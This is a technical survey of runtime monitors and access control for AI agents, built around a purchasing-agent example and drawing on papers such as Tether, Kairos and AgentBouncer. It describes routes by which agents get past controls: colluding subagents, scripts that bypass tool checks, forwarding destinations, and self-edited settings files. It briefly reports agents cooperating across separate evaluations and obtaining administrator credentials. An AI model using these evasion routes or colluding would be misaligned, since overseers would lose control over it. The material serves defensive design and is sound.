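In a graph made up only of subjects, x can obtain a right over z exactly when it already has the right or a chain of take (t) and grant (g) arrows connects it to a subject that does. These arrows can point in either direction. If the chain includes passive objects, some conditions on direction apply. In both cases, an algorithm can find the answer in time proportional to the number of points and arrows in the graph.

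The create rule can add points without limit, but creating a point can't connect two parts of the graph that had no connection before, because only the creator has an arrow to the new point.

### An agent, a subagent and a payment key

An example graph has three points: an agent, a subagent and a payment key. The agent has the grant right (g) over the subagent, because it can pass things to the subagent. The subagent has the right to use the key. The agent has no rights over the key and no take right (t) over the subagent.

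This arrangement looks secure, because rights seem to flow only from the agent to the subagent. However, an arrow connects the agent to a subject that may use the key, so the test says that the agent can obtain that right. Following an example in Snyder, it takes four steps:

1. The agent creates a shared folder and has t and g over it.
2. The agent grants the subagent g over the folder.
3. The subagent grants the folder the right to use the key, which in practice means saving a copy of the key there.
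4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

The third step needs the subagent's help. The linear-time test assumes that every subject cooperates. Snyder also examines theft, in which a subject obtains a right that none of its original holders grants to anyone. Theft is impossible in this graph because the agent would first need t over the subagent, and no subject has that right to pass on. If the harness let the agent read the subagent's memory, though, that access would amount to a t arrow, and the agent could take the key in one step without the subagent's help.

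Snyder's paper also shows how to compute the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread. In this example it is two, the agent and the subagent. A high number is somewhat reassuring when the subjects are employees, who would all have to conspire. It is much less reassuring with subagents, because the agent that starts them usually writes their instructions. OpenAI's agents cooperated in July 2026 even across evaluations that were supposed to be separate. The company should therefore use the test that assumes full cooperation.

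Removing the g arrow would put the key out of the agent's reach, as long as no other chain connected them. But if the agent starts the subagent itself, the create rule lets it have t and g over the subagent from the beginning. A safer design leaves the key with a separate payment program that accepts requests and has no t or g connection to any agent, so the agent can never obtain the key.

The agent can still ask the program to pay. The take-grant graph shows who can obtain which rights, but not what a program with those rights will do at someone else's request. To cover payments leaving the company, the analysis has to follow effects as well as rights.

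### Effective authority

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, define an agent's effective authority as the set of effects that any finite sequence of permitted actions can produce. In symbols,

𝒜(S, L) = {e : a finite sequence of actions, each permitted under L, produces e from state S}.

S is the state of the agent and its surroundings, including its tools, memory, subagents and current task. L is the agent's grant, which lists the resources it may access and the kinds of effect it may have on them. The definition covers sequences because permissions can allow more together than they do separately. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends data over the network may each look harmless, but together they let an agent send a confidential file to a stranger.

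No algorithm can compute exactly, for every agent, what authority it could reach. An agent that may run shell commands can run any program, and deciding whether a program ever produces a given effect is as hard as deciding whether a Turing machine reaches its final state. Because the agent has a command line, the proof doesn't need to encode the Turing machine in access rights. Outside services are another obstacle. For example, the company can't inspect the software a supplier uses to decide whether to offer the agent credit.

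Zhang and Zhang conclude that a real system must use an over-approximation 𝒜#, a set that contains everything in 𝒜 and possibly more. If every effect in 𝒜# is allowed, so is every effect in 𝒜. A check on 𝒜# may reject a harmless arrangement, but it can't approve one that lets the agent produce a forbidden effect.

An engineer at the purchasing company can't predict which programs the agent will write, but she can assume that it will do anything the sandbox permits, such as reading every file in it and contacting every address that the network filter allows. If the sandbox contains a credential for an account with 2,000 dollars, and the filter allows connections to the bank, she counts all 2,000 dollars as within the agent's authority. This will usually be far more than the agent would spend. But if she overlooked a second credential, her estimate would be too low, and a check based on it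 could approve a setup that breaks the company's limit.

The estimate also has to be updated when the agent changes. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which a harness loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. The monitor applies its rules correctly to outdated information about the agent, and approves a software test whose output now leaves the machine. Since that information is never updated, this can happen any number of times.

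Even a monitor that learns of every change may not recognise what the changes do together. For example, an agent might install a software package and later edit a configuration file, both with permission, and the two changes together might open a path to the network. Zhang and Zhang call this "compositional drift" and consider it the main open problem of their model. They have not measured how often it happens in deployed agents.

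The easiest over-approximation to obtain is an effect ceiling, a bound on the agent's effects that the user sets in advance and that nothing the agent does can raise. Choosing a ceiling requires no analysis of what the agent might do, but the system then has to enforce it.

### Enforcement without prediction

A monitor can work without predicting how a run will end. If it can only watch a program and stop it, it can enforce at most what Schneider calls safety properties, which are rules about individual runs. For Harrison and colleagues, by contrast, safety is a claim about every future that the access rules allow.

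His argument starts from a broad definition of a security policy, as any condition on the set of a program's possible runs. Three restrictions follow from the monitor's position:

- The monitor observes only the actual run, so the policy must judge each run without reference to the others.
- The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't tolerate a violation in the hope that a later step will repair it.
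- The monitor has to act at some point, so every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Information-flow rules fail the first restriction because whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the agent would have written in another run, where the secret was different. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as "no messages after reading the confidential file", but this also blocks harmless messages. An effect ceiling can also allow leaks. Zhang and Zhang note that reading a secret and sending a message can each be a permitted effect even when the message gives the secret away.

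Changes to the access matrix fit the three restrictions well. Schneider describes a monitor as a security automaton, a state machine that reads each step the program is about to take and has no transition for forbidden steps. In one of his examples, the automaton's state is the access matrix. The automaton allows an operation if the current matrix contains the necessary right, and it allows a subject to grant rights over an object only if the subject has a control right over that object.

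This matrix can grow in ways that nobody can forecast, but each decision requires looking up only a few cells. Harrison and colleagues note that it is easy to check whether a given command leaks a right from a given matrix, although it is undecidable whether any sequence of commands will ever do so. The company can therefore keep the payment key from the agent without knowing whether the agent could reach it. The monitor only has to recognise and block the step that would give the agent the key.

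Prediction would still be useful, because a monitor may stop a task halfway. If the agent pays for a printer and then needs a forbidden credential to arrange delivery, the monitor enforces the rule, but the company has already paid for a printer that is stuck in a warehouse. A forecast would have revealed the conflict before the agent spent any money. The monitor must also be able to block the forbidden step, and it could not block a bank's decision to raise the company's credit limit. Basin and colleagues call such actions only observable.

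Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors called "edit automata", which can suppress an action without ending the run and can insert actions of their own. *More Enforceable Security Policies* shows that edit automata can enforce every policy that Schneider's monitors can, and others.

For instance, the company might require the agent to enter each account in the finance department's register after opening it. This is not a safety property, because a run that breaks the rule when the agent opens an account can satisfy it again at the next step, when the agent registers the account. A monitor that can only stop the agent would have to forbid new accounts. An edit automaton could hold back the request to open the account until the agent files the entry, and then release both.

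Holding actions back is a problem when the agent needs the result of one action before it can take the next. The bank assigns an account number only when it opens the account, so the agent can't complete the entry beforehand. In this case the monitor would do better to let the request through and file the entry itself. That satisfies the rule unless the monitor crashes between the two steps.

### Restricting, bounding and checking growth

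A company that can't predict in general what authority its agent could reach can restrict the rules by which that authority grows, put an upper bound on it, or check each increase as it happens.

Restriction works best inside software that the company controls. The company's harness can fix which rights a subagent receives and keep credentials in a program that never hands them out. If the rules are as simple as those of take-grant, an engineer can test the whole arrangement before the agent starts and again whenever the graph changes. But the company doesn't set the rules of banks, cloud providers or online shops. A service that lets agents sign up anonymously in effect gives them a create command that the company can't delete.

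An upper bound on an agent's authority can be set without listing the ways the agent might gain it. A cap on the owner's funds, for example, holds however many accounts the agent opens. But the bound is hard to set, because one high enough for the agent's most expensive legitimate task also allows harm of the same size. A cap on money also doesn't limit what an agent can do with a free account.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, cite the undecidability result and don't claim to decide which rights an agent could ever acquire. Their system instead evaluates each new resource separately and must approve it before the agent can use it. The system covers only registered kinds of resources, whose properties software can determine from the provider's records, and it withholds approval if the evidence is missing or ambiguous.

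The proofs in their paper assume that every acquisition, and every later use of what the agent acquires, passes through the system that checks it. If the purchasing agent opens an account through a browser that the system doesn't cover, the system doesn't check that acquisition. The cap on the owner's funds would still limit the company's losses through that account, but only if the monitor detects the money leaving.

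## Where must the monitor sit to see every action?

Whether mediation holds depends on where engineers put the monitor. An action passes through several layers. The model writes a tool call, and the tool dispatcher, a part of the harness, finds and runs the tool. The tool's program asks the operating system to open files and connections, data leaves the machine, and a service such as a bank carries out the request. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) proposes a specification for such monitors and expects their trust properties to differ by layer.

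A payment of 80 dollars to a stationer looks different at each position:

| Position | What the monitor has to go on |
|---|---|
| Tool dispatcher | A call to the tool "pay", with a payee and the amount 80 |
| Proxy for the tool protocol | The same call, as a message to the server that provides the tool |
| System calls | A program opening a connection to a numeric address |
| Boundary of the host machine | A web request to the bank, readable if the monitor can decrypt it |
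| The bank | An order to move 80 dollars between two named accounts |

Now suppose the agent writes a short script that sends the bank the same request. The dispatcher receives only a command to run a script, and so does the proxy, if the command passes through it. The last three rows stay the same.

### The tool dispatcher

The dispatcher is the easiest place to install a monitor, because the tool's name and arguments arrive there already labelled. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a monitor that attaches itself to the software libraries agents use to call their models. When a model's reply contains a tool call, the modified library sends the call to a separate gateway and waits. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, checks it against 22 patterns typical of known attacks, and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person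 to decide.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite, but it also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition. Yuan and colleagues drew the attacks from documented techniques, which AEGIS's patterns also describe, and they warn that new variants may get through. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, a monitor that misses 6 per cent of attacks would have about a 5 per cent chance of blocking all 48 (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05).

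The paper excludes calls made outside the modified library. This exclusion is large for an agent with a command line, because such an agent can write a program that contacts a service directly. A tool the agent acquires during its task is covered only if the agent calls it through the same library.

### A proxy for the tool protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to separate tool servers. A proxy between agent and server can check each message without changes to the model or the servers. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes such a proxy, the Agentic Reference Monitor, written in about 910 lines of Python.

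Some of its checks are fixed limits. It refuses a call to any tool after the hundredth in a session, for example, and refuses a tool whose input format has changed since its first use. Others come from the tool's input format or from the operator's own rules. The most elaborate check uses a graph that records where each piece of data came from. Every source has a trust level τ, with the operator's instructions at the top and the descriptions that tools give of themselves at the bottom. A call c gets the lowest level among all the data that it depends on, directly or through earlier calls:

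trust(c) = min {τ(u) : c depends on u}.

The proxy refuses the call if its trust level falls below a threshold. Suppose the purchasing agent finds an account number in a stranger's e-mail, passes it through a formatting tool and then tries to pay that account. The payment inherits the low trust of the e-mail, even though the number came most recently from a harmless formatter.

The graph also records refusals, because a refusal can reveal information. An agent that asks for a salary record and gets "permission denied" has learned that the record exists, and it could mention this in a later message. No confidential data has moved, so a check that tracks only data would let the message through. Chinaei's proxy links the next call to the refusal and blocks any call linked this way.

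The proxy blocked all three attack scenarios in the tests, while a version without the graph blocked none. Chinaei designed each scenario so that one feature of the graph would decide the outcome, so the tests demonstrate the features but can't give an error rate. The rule about refusals looks too strict for practical use. Chinaei acknowledges that it blocks the next call after a refusal even if the two are unrelated. Taken literally, the published algorithm then records that block as a new refusal, so a single refusal could stop the agent for the rest of the session.

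Chinaei assumes that the agent acts on the outside world only through tool calls and that the proxy is the only path to the tool servers. *Kairos* objects that this makes complete mediation an assumption about how the agent is deployed. If a tool runs code, the proxy can inspect the code sent to the tool but not what the code does when it runs. If the agent connects directly to a new tool server, the proxy receives none of the messages between them.

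### System calls

A program can't open a file, start another program or use the network without making a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. A monitor that checks system calls therefore covers the scripts an agent writes and the tools it has just installed.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind for programming agents. Before the kernel carries out a system call that concerns files, programs, processes or the network, it passes the call to the monitor and waits for an answer. A list of 60 permissions covers routine requests, such as reading shared libraries, and a language model decides the others. The model receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call, and judges whether the access is safe and necessary for the task.

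Checking every request with a model would be too slow. An average task involved 28,167 decisions, and Joos and Pradel estimate that sending nearly all of them to the model would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13. The permission list and a store of earlier answers left 7.8 requests per task for the model, which took about 25 seconds. Stored answers bring back the problem Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, that an old approval may no longer apply. In two of the test attacks, an earlier approval let through an access the model never examined.

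The test combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of getting an agent to pursue them, and hid each of the 340 resulting attacks in a real software-repair task. Without a monitor, 99.41 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With AgentBouncer, 10.59 per cent did. In 85 of the attacks, a tool did its advertised job but also caused damage in the background. Drift, an existing defence that examines only the agent's messages and tool calls, missed all 85, while AgentBouncer missed 6.

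The test also compared monitors that act before an event with those that act after it. AgentSentinel, another existing system, watches events inside the machine and stops the program responsible if a model judges an event harmful. In 24 attacks, the damage was complete before AgentSentinel stopped the program.

System calls contain little information about purpose. Downloading a software package and sending stolen data to a stranger can both appear as an encrypted connection to a numeric address. Joos and Pradel therefore force network traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests and shows the model their addresses and contents. Most of the successful attacks used steps that weren't clearly harmful in themselves, such as reading a sensitive file. In one category, the system showed the model which file a program was trying to change but not what it would write, and 5 of 20 attacks succeeded.

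*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the missing meaning by running each terminal command before checking it against a policy. The command runs in a copy-on-write sandbox, where it can read the real files but its changes go to a temporary layer. Tether records the system calls, holds outgoing network requests in a proxy, and translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", which it checks against the policy. If the policy allows these actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards the temporary layer. It forwards a network request only if the policy permits everything the command has done up to that point.

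Each file has a confidentiality label, and the labels follow the data. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then tries to upload the report again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second because the copy has made the report confidential.

System calls don't show what a program does with data internally, so the translation has to over-approximate. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. A search through every file on the machine counts as reading all the secret ones. Tether blocked 74 harmless runs, 17 of them because of accesses to secret or sensitive files.

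Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of programming agents from two collections. In MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether blocked all 199 adversarial runs and 5 of the 218 benign ones (2.3 per cent). In LinuxArena, it blocked all 145 adversarial runs and 69 of the 1,372 benign ones (5.0 per cent).

The perfect score applies to a selected group of runs, in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind Tether can model. Tether can't follow data through background processes or databases, though it can forbid the agent to use them. Sistla and colleagues also estimate that 28.2 per cent of runs in the first collection and 22.1 per cent in the second require someone or something to read the content. For example, an agent might insert malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. The false-alarm rates may also be too low, because the policy's designers refined it on benchmark runs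 until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones.

A recorded agent can't adapt to a refusal, so the paper adds a test with a live agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of Tether, as the developers repaired gaps in the tracing. The test was small, with ten tasks, and it discarded any action outside the monitor's scope. The repairs also show that the design assumes the tracer catches every way of moving data. Some kernel features transfer data without the usual read and write calls, so Tether has to block access to them.

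### The boundary of the host

If a monitor checks only what leaves the machine, it doesn't have to interpret what happens inside. *Kairos* puts the agent, its tools, its memory and every program it starts inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Three channels lead out: one for files in the user's working directory, one for the network and one for the terminal where the user gives the task. A tool call and a script look the same at this boundary if they have the same effect, and a new tool adds no new channel.

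Every outside effect passes through the monitor, none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. The paper calls this guarantee confinement. It holds even if the agent is entirely hostile, provided that no other channel exists, the host and the monitor work correctly, and the model's provider does not collude with an attacker. The last condition is necessary because the agent exchanges messages with its model over a connection that the monitor records but doesn't restrict.

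Besides confinement, the monitor needs a policy for which effects to release. The policy refuses effects that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from trusted sources and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It defers everything else to a language model or a person.

Deferral lets the monitor hold an action back, as an edit automaton can. The monitor keeps changed files in a temporary copy. If the agent doesn't need a real answer to a network request, the monitor holds the request and returns a stand-in reply so the agent can continue. For example, the purchasing agent could keep working while the monitor held its note to a supplier. But the monitor can't defer a request for the current price of paper, because the agent needs the real answer. It must decide whether to send that request before the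 agent can continue.

By deferring a decision, a monitor can gain evidence that did not exist when the agent acted. In the paper's example, an untrusted guide leads a programming agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Installing such a script is often legitimate, so the monitor holds the change. When the agent later saves its work, the script runs and tries to send a private key to a stranger. The policy blocks that request, and the deciding model then discards the script as well.

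On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark with 629 cases of injected instructions, attacks succeeded in 2.7 per cent of cases with the monitor and 47.0 per cent without it. The agent completed 85.1 per cent of its ordinary tasks with the monitor and 82.7 per cent without it. But AgentDojo's tools are simulated inside one program, with no machine boundary to monitor, so an adapter turned each simulated call into an event. The adapter also passed on tool names and arguments, which a real boundary would not have supplied. The results therefore test the monitor's decision procedure but not the boundary.

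*Kairos* calls this loss of information a semantic gap. At the boundary, a rule can refer to a file path, a destination or the content of a request, but not to "the amount in a call to the payment tool". The monitor also has to infer where values came from by matching text, which fails if the agent deliberately disguises them. In that case, the paper claims only confinement. Holding effects also reduces usefulness. On a different benchmark with more open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held effect kept 90 per cent of their usefulness under attack, compared with 62 per cent for those that continued past two or more.

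### The service that holds the resource

The bank processes every transfer from the company's account, whether it began as a tool call, a script or a stolen card number. It also has the exact amount and payee, so it doesn't need to reconstruct them from system calls. A limit set at the bank doesn't depend on the sandbox or the harness, so it still works if the agent escapes both. The gym in the earlier incident lacked this kind of check.

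However, each service covers only its own resources, so a bank's limit doesn't cover accounts at other banks or credit from suppliers. The bank also has no record of the agent's task or of who is using a card. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the network company Cloudflare, would give each agent a credential that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task, but this would help only with services that check such credentials. A company usually can't install its own monitor at a bank, so it has to rely on the limits the bank offers.

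The purchasing agent is best monitored both at the payment program from the take-grant example and at the boundary of the agent's machine. The payment program holds the bank key and counts the spending. It receives each payee and amount in a fixed format, so the monitor doesn't have to work out amounts from raw web traffic. The boundary lets payment requests out only to that program, which prevents the agent from paying with another credential.

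Silverlock likewise recommends separate checks in the harness and on the network, so that a request that exploits a bug in one is still checked by the other. Both checks share a policy and a record of the task, and an error in either the policy or the record could defeat both checks, so the proposal requires the shared part to refuse requests when it fails.

### What an allowed destination adds

An agent must reach outside services to buy anything, so its operators give it an egress allowlist, a list of the outside destinations that its traffic may reach. The list limits which services the agent can contact directly, but not which others those services will contact for it.

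An agent can reach every service on its allowlist, plus anything those services will contact or act on at a client's request, whether directly or through other services. Suppose the purchasing agent's allowlist contains two suppliers, the payment program, and a translation service. If the translation service fetches any web page whose address a client supplies, the agent can read the whole web through it. If the service also submits forms, the agent can open accounts. In both cases, the boundary monitor records only permitted traffic to the translation service.

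OpenAI's package service was a destination of this kind. Remote tool servers raise the same problem, and Silverlock treats each one as a separate place to enforce rules, with its own access to other systems and routes to the internet. E-mail extends an agent's reach to anyone who might act on a message, including an office manager who can make purchases with the company card.

A service where strangers have accounts can also extend the agent's reach, even if the service contacts no one else. An allowlist entry for a file-sharing site permits uploads to the company's folder and to everyone else's. Silverlock notes that the network layer can usually identify the destination but can restrict the recipient or the operation only if it can read the traffic. Tether's policy comes with a proof that the monitor denies network actions to any host that isn't local, part of the application, or declared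 for the task. The proof covers the agent's own connections but not what a declared host does next.

The network should therefore deny connections by default, for the same reason that the company lists permitted suppliers instead of banned ones. The list of permitted destinations should also be short, because a single destination that forwards requests anywhere makes the agent's reach unlimited. If each destination had a 2 per cent chance of being such a service, independently of the others, a list of 5 would have about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a list of 50 would have about a 64 per cent chance.

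Each destination also belongs in the trusted computing base, because the limit fails if the destination forwards something it shouldn't. Before adding one, an engineer needs to know what it will contact on request, which of its functions the agent can use, and who can change either. She can't get reliable answers for most commercial services, but she can often replace the service with something narrower. A programming agent could use a local store of approved software packages with no internet connection, and the purchasing agent could use a translation program that runs offline and accepts only text.

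Where an agent should be allowed to send data may also depend on what it has already read. Silverlock proposes that when an agent requests protected data, the harness withhold it until every enforcement point has removed the destinations that the policy no longer permits. The agent can't regain those destinations during the same task. Silverlock offers no test results for this design, which would limit leaks to outsiders but couldn't guarantee that the remaining destinations were harmless.

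### Fixed rules and model judges

The monitor still has to decide which actions to allow. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request, can support a proof like the one for the spending cap, and a clever message can't change its answer. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee the request. In Joos and Pradel's example, an agent adds a line to a user's start-up file, which is reasonable if the task is to change the user's settings but suspicious if the task is to update documentation. A general rule will be wrong in one of the two cases, while a language model can read the task and tell them apart.

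Three of the papers measured the benefits and drawbacks of this flexibility. Joos and Pradel removed the model from their own monitor, and *Kairos* did the same, so that each monitor refused everything its rules didn't explicitly allow. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a model reviews commands before they run.

| Monitor | Attacks let through | Effect on honest work |
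|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer, rules and model | 36 of 340 | Agent solved 72.9% of tasks |
| AgentBouncer, rules only | 0 of 340 | Agent solved 8.2% of tasks |
| Kairos, rules and model | 2.7% | Agent completed 85.1% of tasks |
| Kairos, rules only | No measurable difference | Agent completed 42.7% of tasks |
| Tether, rules only | 0 of 344 | Blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 29 of 344 | Blocked 155 of 1,590 harmless runs |
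| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 37 of 344 | Blocked 55 of 1,590 harmless runs |

Rules alone seem to work very badly in AgentBouncer's case and quite well in Tether's, probably because the rules' designers knew different amounts about the task. AgentBouncer's 60 permissions were the same for every task and didn't let the agent write to the code it was supposed to repair. Sistla and colleagues used each task's description to set Tether's file labels and permitted hosts for that task. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for work with a known pattern. Fixing unfamiliar software doesn't have a known pattern the way ordering office supplies does.

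Rules written in advance can also miss attacks while blocking harmless calls. Joos and Pradel tested AgentSpec, a set of rules for tool calls, and found that it let through 28.82 per cent of attacks and caused 25.87 per cent of harmless calls to fail. One of its rules blocked all use of Python, which programming agents need constantly. AgentBouncer wrongly denied something in 3.42 per cent of harmless calls, but caused only 0.25 per cent of harmless calls to fail. It blocks a single system call and lets the rest of the program run, and many programs can do without the access they lost.

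Auto Mode's results show that model judges can be unreliable. With Tether's policy in its instructions, Auto Mode blocked fewer harmless runs but missed more attacks, because it applied the list of permitted hosts inconsistently. Ordinary software can check a name against a list without error. Auto Mode could also reach different verdicts on the same run. The comparison favours Tether, since it includes only runs that Tether can model. It leaves out runs that depend on reading content, where a language model should have the advantage.

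A judge that reads what an attacker wrote can be manipulated. AgentBouncer keeps tool output away from its model, but attackers could still influence the text of the task. Attacks that did so succeeded 14.12 per cent of the time, against 7.06 per cent for other attacks, although most of the successes weren't clearly harmful. In *Kairos*, an attacker that repeatedly rewrote its messages to get past the monitor succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time. The attacks that still succeeded involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's.

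False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare, as Sistla and colleagues point out. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack. At Tether's overall false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent, 1,000 runs would produce one correct block and about 47 mistaken ones. A person who reviewed all these blocks would soon expect every alarm to be false.

A monitor can combine fixed rules with a judge without weakening an invariant. Let I(h, a) be the invariant and J(h, a) the judge's answer. If the monitor releases an action only when both are true, every released action satisfies I, however often the judge is wrong. The design in *Kairos* has the same property for effects that an explicit rule forbids, because its judge decides only deferred effects and can't overturn a refusal. The purchasing company could therefore keep its cap as a fixed rule and let a model judge whether anyone had asked for the toner. A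 mistake by that model could waste money, but it couldn't raise the day's spending above 500 dollars.

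## How is the monitor kept beyond the agent's power to change it?

To be tamper-resistant, the monitor and everything it relies on must be kept where the agent's programs can't write. If the agent can rewrite the day's total, for example, sending every payment through the monitor doesn't help.

### Six things to protect

| Part of the monitor | What separates it from the agent | If the agent can write to it |
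|---|---|---|
| Code | A separate process, under an account the agent can't use | The agent can replace the check with one that always approves |
| Rules | An administrator's account, or a signing key on another machine | It can raise the cap to 5,000 dollars or add a supplier |
| Counters | A database that only the monitor's account can change | It can reset the day's total to zero |
| Approval channel | The approver's own device and account | It can approve its own requests |
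| Log | Another machine that accepts new entries but no changes | It can hide what it did |
| Credentials | A payment program or key store that never hands them out | It can substitute a credential for another account |

For credentials, read access is already enough to void the limit.

The approval channel is easy to overlook. If the office manager approves large orders by replying to an e-mail, an agent that can send mail from her account can approve its own orders. *Codex*, OpenAI's programming agent, can leave approvals to a subagent. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the subagent receives the planned action and the recent context. The agent can't write the subagent's answer, but its earlier messages and actions may be part of that context.

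An approval should also specify exactly what it permits. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a user approves a reply, and the monitor then lets the agent send one message with any content. An injected instruction uses up the approval to send private data, and the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the injected call can't send anything else.

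A log can't stop an action, but it lets the company find out about a breach and reconstruct a lost total. Saltzer and Schroeder called this compromise recording, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* makes it a central part of its design, with records that reveal tampering. A common way to build such records is a hash chain. Each entry rₙ comes with a short fingerprint

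hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing entry 40 changes h₄₀ and every later fingerprint. However, an agent that can rewrite the whole file can recompute them all. Someone therefore has to keep recent fingerprints where the agent can't write. If the company copies the latest one to another machine every hour, the agent can alter at most about an hour of entries without leaving a mismatch.

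### Why programming agents are a hard case

The purchasing agent never needs to edit a configuration file, so the company can deny it write access to all of them. A programming agent routinely edits such files, such as when adding a library or changing how a project is built. Some files in the same project folder may control the agent itself, for example by setting which commands run without confirmation and which tool servers start. Developers keep them there so the whole team shares the settings.

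Microsoft's programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, had a flaw through which it could change its settings file without the user's approval, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. The flaw has since been corrected.

A month later, VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the release notes for Microsoft's code editor, announced a confirmation step for edits to certain files. By default it covers common system folders, files outside the project, and files whose names begin with a dot, which often hold settings. But the check is part of the editing tool, so a script can write to a settings file without triggering it. VS Code's current guidance warns that the check doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools, and that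 modes with automatic approval can bypass it.

The operating system can close that gap by blocking the write itself. According to a description of Codex on Mintlify, a documentation host, the folder with Codex's own configuration stays read-only even inside areas where the agent may write. The rule then applies to both edits and scripts, as long as they run inside the sandbox.

Another remedy lets the agent edit the project's settings but limits what those settings can do. Let A be the set of actions the administrator allows, U the set the user allows, and W the set the project's own files allow. If the monitor permits only

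A ∩ U ∩ W,

an agent with full control over W can shrink its permissions but never extend them beyond A ∩ U. The design fails if a later setting can override an earlier one. In Snowflake's *Permission modes*, for example, the last matching pattern decides whether a file edit needs approval, so whoever can append a pattern can remove a protection. Zed's *Tool Permissions*, the documentation of another code editor, puts built-in security rules first and lets no setting override them. That protects the built-in rules, though not the rules that users add in their settings.

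A user's decision to trust a project also goes out of date when the agent edits the project's files. VS Code asks for this decision before it runs the project's code, and once the user agrees, tool servers configured in the project can start without a separate prompt.

### How much code has to be free of flaws

The separations in the table depend on the software that enforces them. Separate accounts keep the agent away from the counter only if the operating system's kernel has no flaw that lets one account act as another. The sandbox and the kernel are therefore part of the trusted computing base, and isolation methods differ in how much of this code the agent can reach.

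A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files and the network, but the processes still use the host's kernel. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code. A given machine runs only a fraction of them, and a filter can block many system calls, but the remaining code is far too large to analyse completely. A flaw in that code could let the agent escape the container and gain access to a monitor on the same host.

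A virtual machine has its own kernel and is run by a hypervisor, software that also provides its simulated disks and network cards. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor and these simulated devices. A purpose-built hypervisor can be much smaller than a general-purpose kernel, although many hypervisors also rely on part of the host's kernel.

If the monitor runs on a separate host, the agent can reach it only through the network, so the only exposed code is that host's network software and the program that reads requests. The company can keep that program small by limiting each request to a payee and an amount in a fixed format.

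Suppose exposed code contains on average one usable flaw per 100,000 lines, scattered at random. The chance that N lines contain none is then e^(−N/100,000), which falls as N grows. The line counts below are invented for the example.

| Boundary | Exposed lines | Expected flaws | Chance of no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Virtual machine | 50,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
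| Separate host | 5,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

Real flaws aren't evenly spread, and heavily tested code has fewer of them. The calculation also ignores the tools used to administer the machines. If one administrator credential controls both hosts and the agent can obtain it, the second host adds little protection. OpenAI's agents gained that kind of access in July 2026.

A sandbox also restricts only the programs that run in it. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* says that its sandbox doesn't cover every tool and advises users to control the others through approvals. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, also from VS Code, likewise treats the sandbox as a complement to approval checks. A tool that runs outside the sandbox with the user's access to the machine could rewrite the monitor's rules even if the sandbox had no flaws.

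### Failing closed

Monitors crash, lose their network connection and receive requests they can't interpret. When this happens, a monitor fails closed if the action doesn't go ahead and fails open if it does. The five-plane architecture requires every part that enforces a decision to confirm it before the action proceeds.

Whether a monitor fails closed depends partly on the software that calls it. In some agent frameworks, the monitor is a function that the framework runs before each tool call, and it refuses a call by raising an error. *Agenra* points out that a framework that logs this error and then runs the tool anyway breaks mediation. The payment program avoids this problem because it holds the bank key. If it stops, nothing else in the system can pay, so the company doesn't have to rely on an error handler.

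If the payment program restarts and can't find the day's total, it should set the total to the full daily allowance of 500 dollars. Resetting it to zero would give the agent a new allowance after every crash that destroyed the record.

Companies can also apply the principle when choosing a harness. According to VS Code's guidance, Claude and Codex, two other agents it can run, can't enforce the restrictions that an organisation sets for Copilot. When those restrictions apply, VS Code disables both agents unless an administrator permits them.

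If the monitor fails closed, anyone who can crash it can stop all purchasing. The company may therefore want an emergency route around it, and that route needs as much protection as the monitor.

### Agenra, a monitor with a verified core

*Agenra*'s core is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs about the programs written in it. The core runs as its own process and holds the counters and other security records. Python code passes requests to the core and runs the tools.

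In the paper's main example, an agent is allowed to send Alice the public part of a confidential report once.

1. The Python layer looks up which stored values the agent wants to send and passes the request to the core.
2. The core checks that the text came from the approved redaction step, that the address matches the one from a designated directory, and that two separate permission lists, the user's and the application's, both have a use left.
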